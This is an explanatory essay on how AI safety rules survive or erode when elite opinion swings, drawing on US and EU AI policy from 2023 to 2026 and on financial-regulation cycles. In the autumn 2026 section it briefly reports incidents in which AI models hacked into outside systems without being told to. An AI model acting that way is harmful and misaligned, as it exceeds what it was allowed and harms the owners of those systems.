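# Designing AI safety rules that survive sharp reversals in elite opinion

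## What does it mean for a safety rule to survive a change of political mood?

AI safety rules are legal duties and public promises meant to limit serious harm from artificial intelligence. Such a rule may require a developer to test a model before release, guard it against theft or report an accident to a regulator. Governments tend to write safety rules when officials and experts are alarmed, but that alarm fades. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for instance, lasted until his successor revoked it in January 2025. A rule's durability is how long it keeps its legal force and practical effect after the people who made it lose power or interest. A rule can lose its practical effect while keeping its legal force, as when a law stays on the books for decades but nobody obeys it.

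The mood that matters most is elite opinion, the prevailing view among the officials, legislators, executives, experts and commentators who shape policy, rather than public opinion, which is what a survey of the whole population would find. Drawing on earlier research, *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) reports that voters seldom lead efforts to repair outdated policies. Well-placed politicians and organised groups lead most of them, largely out of public sight. Voters can be crucial when an issue is prominent, but even then somebody usually has to bring it to their attention. A duty on a few AI companies affects most people less directly than a minimum wage or a welfare benefit does, so voters would, if anything, probably matter less there.

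Elite opinion can swing towards deregulation or towards panic. In a swing towards deregulation, policymakers come to see a rule as a cost to industry or a handicap against foreign rivals, and they look for ways to loosen it. In a swing towards panic, an accident or an alarming discovery leads them to demand strict measures at once, with little time to ask whether the measures work. The two swings call for different protections, because a provision that stops the next government from repealing a sensible rule will also preserve whatever a legislature passes in a panic.

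### An invented rule

Suppose a government requires AI companies to report test results that show dangerous capabilities. A developer must tell a federal safety office within fifteen days if it finds that its model can give real help to somebody making a biological weapon. The rule applies only to developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

That definition changes as the technology does, so the drafters need a more stable criterion. One option is a compute threshold, which imposes a duty when training a model takes more than a set number of operations. Another is a capability trigger, which imposes a duty when tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability. The invented rule uses both. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must run the tests, and it must report if they find such an ability.

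### Who can undo what

The same duty could be set out in a voluntary commitment, an executive order, an agency rule, a statute or a treaty, listed here in order of increasing legal weight. The steps for undoing them differ between countries, and the ones described below are American.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep. If the reporting duty took this form, any developer could withdraw by publishing a blog post, or stop sending reports without announcing it.

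An executive order is a written directive from the President, and it has legal force only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives him the power. As Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), an order does not lapse when its author leaves office, but a later President can revoke it with a new one, immediately and without consulting anybody. In April 1992 the elder President Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, the younger Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. Congress can repeal an order that rests on powers Congress delegated, refuse to fund it, or write its terms into statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. Congress rarely repeals an order, because a President who likes it can veto the repeal and one who dislikes it can revoke it himself.

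Agency rules, also called regulations, take more work to remove. A department or regulator makes them under power delegated by Congress. It publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule, which normally takes effect at least thirty days later. To repeal the rule, it must generally repeat this process. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that courts then expect the agency to give good reasons for the new policy, explain the change from the old one, address any earlier factual findings that point the other way, and consider people who have relied on the existing rule. Courts apply the same scrutiny to a repeal as to a new rule, so the procedure slows an agency adding rules in a panic about as much as one removing them.

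This protection has gaps. An agency may skip public comment if it shows "good cause." A new administration can withdraw a finished rule that has not yet appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Guidance documents, in which an agency explains how it interprets the law, are usually easier to withdraw than rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*.

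Congress can also overturn a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets both houses pass a fast-track resolution that the President may sign or veto. If the rule is overturned, the agency cannot issue another in "substantially the same form" unless a later law permits it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2020). A safety office that lost its reporting rule this way might end up worse off than if it had never issued one, because a friendlier government could not restore the rule without a new law.

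Only a later statute can change a statute. At the federal level, that takes a majority in both houses and the President's signature, or two thirds of each house to override his veto. A state legislature could also enact the reporting duty, but then either a later state statute could repeal it or federal law could override it, which is called preemption.

Treaties bind governments to one another, but in American practice they are surprisingly easy to undo. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but contains no procedure for ending one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* notes. In January 2026 President Trump directed the United States to leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992 without opposition. The convention requires only a year's notice. On the mainstream legal view, set out in Just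 Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, a President may do this alone unless the Senate or Congress has set limits, though no court has settled the question. Some legal experts think Congress would have to approve, as Reuters reported in *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* (2026).

Presidents also make international commitments by executive agreement, with no Senate vote. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) recounts that this practice worried Congress enough that in 1972 it passed a law requiring the Secretary of State to send it the texts. So rules with more legal weight are not always harder to undo, since a President acting alone can undo a treaty more easily than a statute.

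### Five ways to fail

Even if a federal statute contains the invented duty and the safety office fills in the details by agency rule, the duty can fail in five ways. The most obvious is repeal, where Congress passes an act that deletes the duty after a public debate and a recorded vote.

Rewriting the rule attracts less attention. The office keeps the requirement to report "dangerous" results but redefines the word, or it exempts every company that has an internal safety policy. The third way is to stop enforcing the rule, by announcing that the office will not fine anyone for failing to report. Governments can also leave their own obligations in place without meeting them. The United States did not submit a mandatory report on its greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, while it was still a party to the climate convention, and Just Security suggests that formal withdrawal may make little practical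 difference.

The US Treasury stopped enforcing a reporting rule against domestic companies and rewrote it in quick succession. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress enacted in January 2021, requires companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owns them. The Treasury's rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. Lawsuits and injunctions followed. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not penalise US citizens or domestic companies, either under the existing deadlines or after a planned change to the rule. Foley & Lardner's *Treasury Department Announces Suspension of Enforcement of Corporate Transparency Act* (2025) reproduces the press release.

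The change came on 26 March in an interim final rule, which an agency issues without first inviting comments. It exempted every domestic company, so only about 20,000 foreign ones still had to report, roughly one in 1,600 of the original number. In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, trace its legal basis to the Act, which lets the Treasury exempt any class of companies whose reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to law enforcement. Congress never had to vote on a repeal. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the department will also delete the information Americans had already filed. A later government that restored the duty would have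 to collect it again.

The fourth way a rule can fail is that the office enforcing it loses budget or staff. Suppose a safety office has six people who can judge a biological weapons test, and a hiring freeze leaves it with one. Companies keep sending the reports the law requires, but they pile up unread. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) use the title phrase for attacks on an agency's capacity, such as leaving posts empty, sidelining experts, moving resources elsewhere, loading staff with busywork, and damaging the agency's reputation. They distinguish it from "substantive" deregulation, which covers repealing particular rules and shifts in enforcement.

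Freeman and Jacobs argue that substantive changes usually have to follow legal procedures, which makes them visible, open to challenge in court and fairly easy for the next administration to reverse. (The Treasury's press release suggests that non-enforcement can be faster.) Structural changes mostly escape review, partly because the law on agency procedure exempts matters of management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements, and a successor must spend time rebuilding before it can govern. Freeman and Jacobs find examples in the Nixon, Reagan and first Trump administrations, and their *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (2025) extends the analysis to the second Trump administration. They add that a President of any party could use the same tools.

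Rewriting, non-enforcement and the loss of budget or staff are all forms of erosion, the weakening of a rule that stays on the books. The fifth way to fail is policy drift, in which a rule loses its effect without anyone acting, because the world changes and the text does not. The standard example is a minimum wage that is not tied to inflation and so buys less each year. Under the invented rule, developers might learn to reach the same dangerous ability with a tenth of the computation, and their models would then fall below the threshold. Drift can also widen a policy's reach, as Galvin and Hacker found with American welfare and disability insurance. If 10^26 operations became an ordinary amount, the testing duty would apply to hundreds of harmless models and the office would have more paperwork than it could handle.

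Galvin and Hacker report that drift is most likely where politics is polarised, where many actors can block a change and where a policy has weak provisions for automatic updating. This is a problem for anyone who wants a durable rule, because the obstacles that protect a statute from repeal also prevent lawmakers from fixing it.

### What to fix and what to leave adjustable

Andrew Jordan and Brendan Moore, who study European climate policy, separate three dimensions of durability in *The durability–flexibility dialectic* (2022). The first is how long a policy's instruments, such as a particular regulation or tax, stay in force. The second is whether its goals hold steady. The third is its outcomes, or whether it keeps delivering the benefits people expected. A policy can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, the Corporate Transparency Act is still in force but achieves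 nothing with respect to American companies.

Researchers usually consider a policy instrument durable if it lasts at least one electoral cycle, and ideally two. Jordan and Moore, in *Durable climate policies for turbulent times*, consider this far too short for climate change. They count 58 climate instruments that the EU adopted between 1992 and 2019, of which 48 were still in force at the end of that period. Of those adopted before 2015, all but three lasted five years or more, and the exceptions were voluntary agreements on the energy efficiency of dishwashers, televisions and water heaters. A voluntary agreement on car emissions also ended, but the EU replaced it with a binding regulation, so an instrument's short life does not always mean that a policy has failed.

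Jordan and Moore's main finding in *Durable by Design?* (2020) is that the most durable and effective policies locked some elements in place and left others flexible enough to prevent drift. One example is the EU's emissions trading system, which makes industries hold tradable allowances for the carbon they emit. The 2003 directive that created it fixed detailed monitoring of the industries involved. It also contained a review clause, which required the rules to be re-examined at a set time but kept them in force meanwhile, and the review led to a new directive in 2009. Later the EU added a reserve that adjusts the supply of allowances automatically when demand changes. The EU also set targets for fixed dates, often promising to revisit them in light of international events, and each time it replaced a target it chose a stricter one. Jordan and Moore call this approach "active durability",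 meaning that the package as a whole has to last but any single piece of it may change.

Drafters can also use a sunset clause, which goes further than a review clause because it ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Another option is an independent agency, a regulator whose heads, budget or decisions are legally protected from direct control by the government of the day. This often includes removal protection, a legal bar on dismissing the agency's head except for stated causes such as neglect of duty.

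The European evidence is a limited guide to sharp reversals. Jordan and Moore note that the EU's commitment to cutting emissions remained stable throughout, so the policies they studied were never tested by a government that wanted to abandon the whole project. They also leave open whether anybody designed the policies to last. They judge that, for most of its existence, the emissions trading system was too big to dismantle and too ineffective to put the EU on course for its long-term target.

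For the invented rule, their finding would mean fixing the duty to report in statute and letting the safety office update the threshold and the list of tests. That guards against drift, but it also gives the office the kind of power that the Treasury used to exempt nearly every company from the Corporate Transparency Act. Much therefore depends on how the statute words the power to update. For example, it could let the office replace an outdated test with a better one but let only Congress exempt a whole class of developers.

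Durability is not good in itself. Jordan and Moore cite the EU's Common Agricultural Policy as a locked-in policy that can do as much harm as a fragile one. They also note that a policy that cannot adjust to what voters now want is hard to defend on democratic grounds. The reporting duty could also do lasting harm. After a frightening incident, a legislature might extend it to every unexpected test result, with heavy fines for late reports. Companies would then have a reason to run fewer tests, and the public would know less about dangerous models than before. If the legislature had also made the duty very hard to amend, this mistake would be as durable as a good rule.

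## How has official opinion on AI safety swung since 2023, and which measures outlived the swings?

American federal policy on AI safety has reversed twice in three years. In 2023 the Biden administration imposed reporting requirements on the largest developers. The Trump administration dropped them in 2025, but by June 2026 it was asking to see the most capable models before release. Some of what Biden's officials set up was still operating under new names in late 2026.

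### The 2023 order and its revocation

The first alarm followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That year the White House also got leading developers to promise to test their systems before release, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's briefing.

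Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Most of its roughly 36 pages told federal agencies to study things, write guidance or set standards. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* counts only two principal sets of regulations in it, one for AI developers and one for cloud companies. Developers that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

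Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required developers to report regularly, but never finalized it.

### Deregulation in 2025

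In February 2025 Vice President Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." The administration left its AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, out of the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

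The US did not rename its AI Safety Institute until 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The name in the Axios headline came from a draft that still included the word "safety". In May, Lutnick's department had also dropped a Biden-era rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of some powerful models. It did so two days before companies had to start complying.

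Congress did not go as far as the White House wanted. The House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. On 11 December Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. State legislators of both parties said they had no plans to stop legislating, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, and by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier models. Elite opinion in 2025 was less uniform than the President's orders suggest.

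### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said the model was too dangerous to release to the public, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Officials who had treated AI safety as an obstacle to innovation now had a national security problem, because the model could help an attacker break into banks, hospitals and government networks.

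Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. He called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed a version in private on 2 June. Accounts differ on how much had changed. BGR calls the signed text scaled back, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the May draft as nearly identical. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period of access to new models fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month in the final one. These accounts are compatible if the 90-day request had already been dropped by 21 May.

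The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

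Trump's order uses a capability trigger instead of the compute threshold in Biden's order. The trigger is narrow because it tests for hacking but not for biological weapons or loss of control. Levi and colleagues see some continuity between the order and the promises Biden obtained in 2023, since both rest on developers' consent. The law firm King & Spalding, in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), called the order the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance to date.

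### Does a developer now need federal approval?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the ban covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everybody.

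On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

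The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic about three weeks after imposing them. Lutnick wrote on X that "a license is no longer required" to export the models or transfer them within a country (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). On 8 July Axios reported that OpenAI had the administration's "green light" for a broad launch.

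Commentators disagree about what to call this. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps amount to a licensing system, with the export controls on Anthropic serving as an implicit threat to everyone else. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same view and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Axios, in another issue of its *AI+ Government* newsletter, called it a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

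The order's framework, however, gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models. Levi and colleagues found no penalty for companies that stay out, although they thought those companies might be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. A commentary in Just Security argues that courts would immediately block mandatory permits that lacked a basis in statute.

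That legal argument is probably right about the order, but the government used existing export control law against Anthropic, not the order. The Center for American Progress calls the controls a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c), but that clause limits only what officials may do under section 3. A developer can therefore have good reason to wait for approval even if it has no legal duty to seek it. Both companies with a new model of this kind waited in June and July 2026.

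It is harder to establish whether the practice has lasted. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one exemption, but officials kept the document secret. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who may read it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent sources. The secrecy matters as much for durability as the label does, because officials can drop an unpublished practice without telling anybody, and a company that wants to hold them to it has no text to cite.

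### Concern widens in the autumn

By September the worry extended beyond Mythos. Companies had disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked into outside systems without being told to. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret as concern about such threats grew. On 29 September Trump met technology executives in Washington and signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal documents with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The companies signed a separate accord the same day. Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy.

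*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that companies, their employees, researchers and governments had all grown more vocal about regulating frontier AI. The companies' "urgent" calls came with varied proposals and few clear rules, and some competitors, campaigners and governments pushed back. Members of Congress were drafting bills by then, but none had become law by early December.

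### Europe postpones part of its law

The European Union went through a milder version of the 2025 swing. Its AI Act, a binding law with heavy penalties, came into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The strictest cover "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, after complaints from industry and because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

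The EU did not postpone the Act's separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which are the parts closest to frontier safety and began in August 2025. Unlike the American reversal, the European one took months of public negotiation, changed only part of the law, and set a date on which the postponed duties will begin unless legislators act again.

### What lasted, by type of instrument

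The period works as a rough natural experiment, because one change of political mood hit many kinds of instrument at about the same time.

| Instrument | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Order 14110, October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Proposed agency rule | Regular reports from developers, September 2024 | The Commerce Department never finished it |
| Agency rule not yet binding | Export licences for chips and model weights, January 2025 | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
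| Office inside an existing agency | US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Commerce changed its name and mission, and it still tests models |
| Office inside a ministry | UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Ministers changed its name and focus, and it still tests models |
| Voluntary agreement | US testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Both companies were still working with the institute in September 2025 |
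| State statute | Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Still on the books in October 2026, despite federal opposition |
| EU statute, high-risk duties | AI Act | Legislators postponed them by 12 to 16 months |
| EU statute, general-purpose duties | AI Act | They began on time in August 2025 |

Legal form clearly made a difference. A president could revoke Order 14110 with a signature, but could not repeal a state law and had to sue, threaten or ask Congress for help. Timing seems to have mattered too. The proposed reporting rule, the export rule and Europe's high-risk duties all failed or were delayed before anyone had to obey them. At that stage, companies have not yet spent much on complying and nobody relies on the rule, so officials can cancel it without taking anything away.

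But the measures also differed in how much they burdened companies. A testing agreement that companies sign willingly burdens them little, so an administration hostile to regulation had less reason to end it than to end a compulsory report. The agreement may therefore have survived more because it was mild than because agreements are durable. The state laws are better evidence, since they impose duties and a determined opponent failed to remove them. All this evidence also comes from a single swing towards deregulation, and by the end of 2026 less than two years had passed since the revocation.

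### How the US institute outlived its order

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to carry out work that Executive Order 14110 had assigned to the department. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that Congress created in 1901. When Trump revoked the order, he cancelled the assignments but did not abolish the institute.

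The testing agreements also had a separate basis. OpenAI and Anthropic signed them with the institute in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, but enough staff stayed to continue testing. In September 2025 both companies published accounts of their work with the renamed centre, whose researchers had found security flaws in an OpenAI agent and tested Anthropic's safeguards. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

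Lutnick presented the 2025 renaming as a break, saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," as CIO Dive reported. But the draft announcement described by Axios kept largely the same responsibilities, and MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission would continue under a new name. Later events mostly support MacKenzie. The centre took a third name after the September 2026 order on terminology, but NIST's page under that name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

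The centre now also assesses foreign models, such as those of the Chinese developer Z.ai, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These new tasks gave a government that distrusted safety regulation its own reasons to keep the staff. When opinion swung back toward alarm in April 2026, the government already had staff who could test frontier models and contracts that let them do so. If it had closed the office in 2025, it would have had to recruit those staff during the alarm.

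But the institute did not regain the central role. Under the June order, the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models count as covered, while the centre leads unclassified tests. The centre's independence is also in doubt. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November.

### Public opinion moved less

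In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025. The public grew worried at about the same time as the experts, and stayed worried while federal policy reversed. About half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2025. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development.

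Pew's question is about daily life, so it imperfectly measures what people think about frontier models. The 2025 figures also predate Mythos, so they cover the swing towards deregulation but not the swing back. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress described growing public distrust, much of it directed at data centres, but offered no poll showing how far opinion had moved.

Steady public concern did not save Order 14110, which fits Galvin and Hacker's finding that politicians and organised groups, rather than voters, usually take the lead. Public concern may have made the moratorium on state laws harder for senators to defend, but Republican governors and attorneys general had also lobbied against it, and the vote alone cannot show which pressure mattered more.

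## Why are rules made after a scare later weakened, and is the weakening a mistake?

American AI policy has reversed only twice, too few times to establish a pattern, but financial regulation has a much longer record. For three centuries, governments have tended to write strict rules after market crashes and loosen them in good times. Legal scholars broadly agree that this happens, but they disagree about whether the mistake is writing the strict rules or loosening them later.

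### How the cycle works

John Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, calls the pattern of tightening and then weakening rules the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Most people ignore financial regulation until they lose their savings or their job in a crash, and then they demand action. Coffee's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* credits the laws that follow to "political entrepreneurs", who take on the work of organising an angry but scattered public. Once the economy recovers, people turn to other matters and the coalition breaks up, but the banks' lobbyists keep working. Regulators still have to write the detailed rules, and by then they hear mostly from the industry. They write weaker rules than the law's sponsors wanted and enforce them half-heartedly. Eventually the legislature trims the law itself.

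Coffee takes his explanation from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake usually beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $50 million a year each and saves 100 million customers $10 a year each. The customers gain $1 billion a year, twice what the banks lose. But each bank has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly any customer would give up a weekend to defend $10, especially since she would keep the saving if other people did the work.

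*Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (McDonnell, 2013) adds a psychological cause. People give too much weight to recent and vivid events, which psychologists call availability bias. Regulators and bankers share this bias, so even honest, well-informed officials relax when no large bank has failed for years. McDonnell thinks rules should ideally tighten during a boom, when investors borrow recklessly, and loosen after a crash, when businesses struggle to get loans, but governments usually do the opposite.

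Coffee's earliest example is the South Sea Company, whose shares collapsed in 1720. Parliament responded by banning joint-stock companies that lacked a royal charter, and the ban lasted until the railways needed to raise huge amounts of capital. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the federal securities laws and the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Coffee dates the loosening of these laws to the 1980s and McDonnell to the early 1970s, so they held for about forty years or more.

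### The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts

More recent laws were weakened sooner. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(b) required an outside auditor to vouch for management's assessment of a company's internal controls, the procedures that guard against error and fraud in its accounts. In 2004 the new audit regulator interpreted this as requiring a full audit, which was very expensive for small companies. The regulator relaxed its standard in 2006, and Congress exempted the smallest firms in 2010 and many newer companies in 2012. Coffee accepts that the original requirement went too far.

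Coffee is much more critical of what happened to the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Many observers partly blamed the crisis on bonuses that rewarded bankers for closing risky deals, so section 956 of the Act required regulators to restrict pay that could lead to serious losses. In 2011 they proposed a rule that would have let each large bank's board decide which employees, beyond its senior executives, could cause such losses. The industry resisted even that, and the regulators never adopted it. A 2016 draft would have held back up to 60 per cent of top executives' bonuses for four years, but they did not adopt that either, and the Trump administration shelved the project. When Coffee wrote in 2018, section 956 was still law, but no rules implemented it.

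Other parts of the Act lost force more gradually. In 2018 regulators proposed dropping their presumption that any position held for less than 60 days broke the Volcker Rule, which bars banks from trading securities for their own profit. Congress cancelled the new consumer finance bureau's rules on car loans and raised the size at which banks face the strictest supervision. Enforcement fell too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, brought 15 new cases against public companies in the first half of fiscal 2018, 67 per cent fewer than a year earlier.

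The retreat began in 2012, and the main rollback law of 2018 had some support from both parties, so Coffee does not attribute most of the weakening to President Trump. He thinks Dodd-Frank was unusually vulnerable because it was meant to reduce systemic risk, the danger that one large failure will bring down other institutions. Voters find systemic risk abstract, and nearly everybody likes easy credit. Even unions and pension funds, which normally represent investors, may side with the banks if tighter rules would mean fewer loans and jobs.

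Europe had not retreated in the same way by 2018. Coffee suggests this is because no single election can change who runs the European Union, although he allows that its retreat may have been late. The slow and partial postponement of the AI Act fits his account fairly well.

### The case that crisis laws are mistakes

Roberta Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, thinks the main mistake happens when the rules are first made. Under her "Iron Law" of American financial regulation, Congress acts in a crisis, before anybody understands what went wrong. Because it has no time to design a remedy, it adopts proposals that campaigners had already prepared. These contain errors, partly because financial firms change their behaviour in response to any rule. The errors are then hard to correct, because a repeal must pass both houses and survive any presidential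 veto.

One of Romano's examples is Section 404(b), which Congress copied from a 1991 banking law. She says nobody analysed whether the same procedure would suit public companies of every size. Dodd-Frank did not reform Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies at the centre of the crisis, yet it required manufacturers to disclose their use of minerals from conflict zones. Paul Mahoney, another legal scholar, suggested in an interview with the University of Virginia that such gaps arise because officials trying to avoid blame after a crisis tend to overlook any cause that points to their own decisions.

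Romano and Coffee even disagree about how fast Congress and the regulators cut back section 404(b). Coffee says they did it "quickly", as usually happens with flaws in crisis laws. Romano points out that it took eight years and an act of Congress to exempt only the smallest firms. Changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery took eleven years, and repealing the core of Glass-Steagall took decades.

Romano also rejects the idea that organised banks face a helpless public. Unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies are always active in Washington, and businesses often disagree among themselves, as large and small firms did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She also accuses Coffee of contradicting himself by claiming that the industry controls the agencies while relying on them to correct bad laws.

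The two claims are compatible, because an agency that gives the industry whatever it wants will remove harmful rules along with useful ones. But if officials do this, Coffee has a different problem, because their weakening a rule is no evidence of whether it was good.

Some of Romano's evidence points to a problem other than haste. She blames the Basel accords, in which central bankers agreed how much capital banks must hold, for encouraging banks to buy the mortgage securities that later collapsed. Those officials were experts who spent about six years on the second accord. If they failed too, slower lawmaking would not have been enough, and the deeper difficulty is predicting how firms will adapt.

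Her best example of a scare overriding good evidence is a rule restricting short selling (betting that a share price will fall). In 2004 the SEC lifted the restrictions for a random selection of shares as an experiment. The results persuaded it to abolish the rule in 2007. After the financial crisis, under pressure from critics of the repeal, it brought back a limited version.

### Three models of the cycle

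McDonnell sorts the scholarship into three models. Their accounts of what happens are mostly the same, but they differ on which politicians, officials and lobbyists to trust.

| | Too strict after crises, too lax in booms | Mainly too strict after crises | Mainly too lax in booms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-run level of regulation** | Roughly right | Too high | Too low |
| **Lobbying in normal times** | Industry dominates | Fairly balanced | Industry dominates |
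| **Public pressure after a crisis** | Often ill-informed | Ignorant | Mostly in the public interest |
| **Lightly regulated markets** | Unstable | Work fairly well | Deeply unstable |
| **Difficulty of regulating well** | Hard | Very hard | Manageable |

McDonnell names Romano as a leading supporter of the view that crisis laws are the main problem. Coffee is closest to the view that the main problem is deregulation. McDonnell prefers a model in which governments overreact both when they regulate and when they deregulate, and he uses American history to argue for it.

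Some of Romano's allies hold that little deregulation happens even in booms. McDonnell replies that regulators loosened Glass-Steagall for several decades before Congress repealed its main provision in 1999. They also left new products such as credit default swaps largely unregulated, a form of policy drift. Even so, American finance was still far more regulated just before the 2008 crisis than it had been before 1933.

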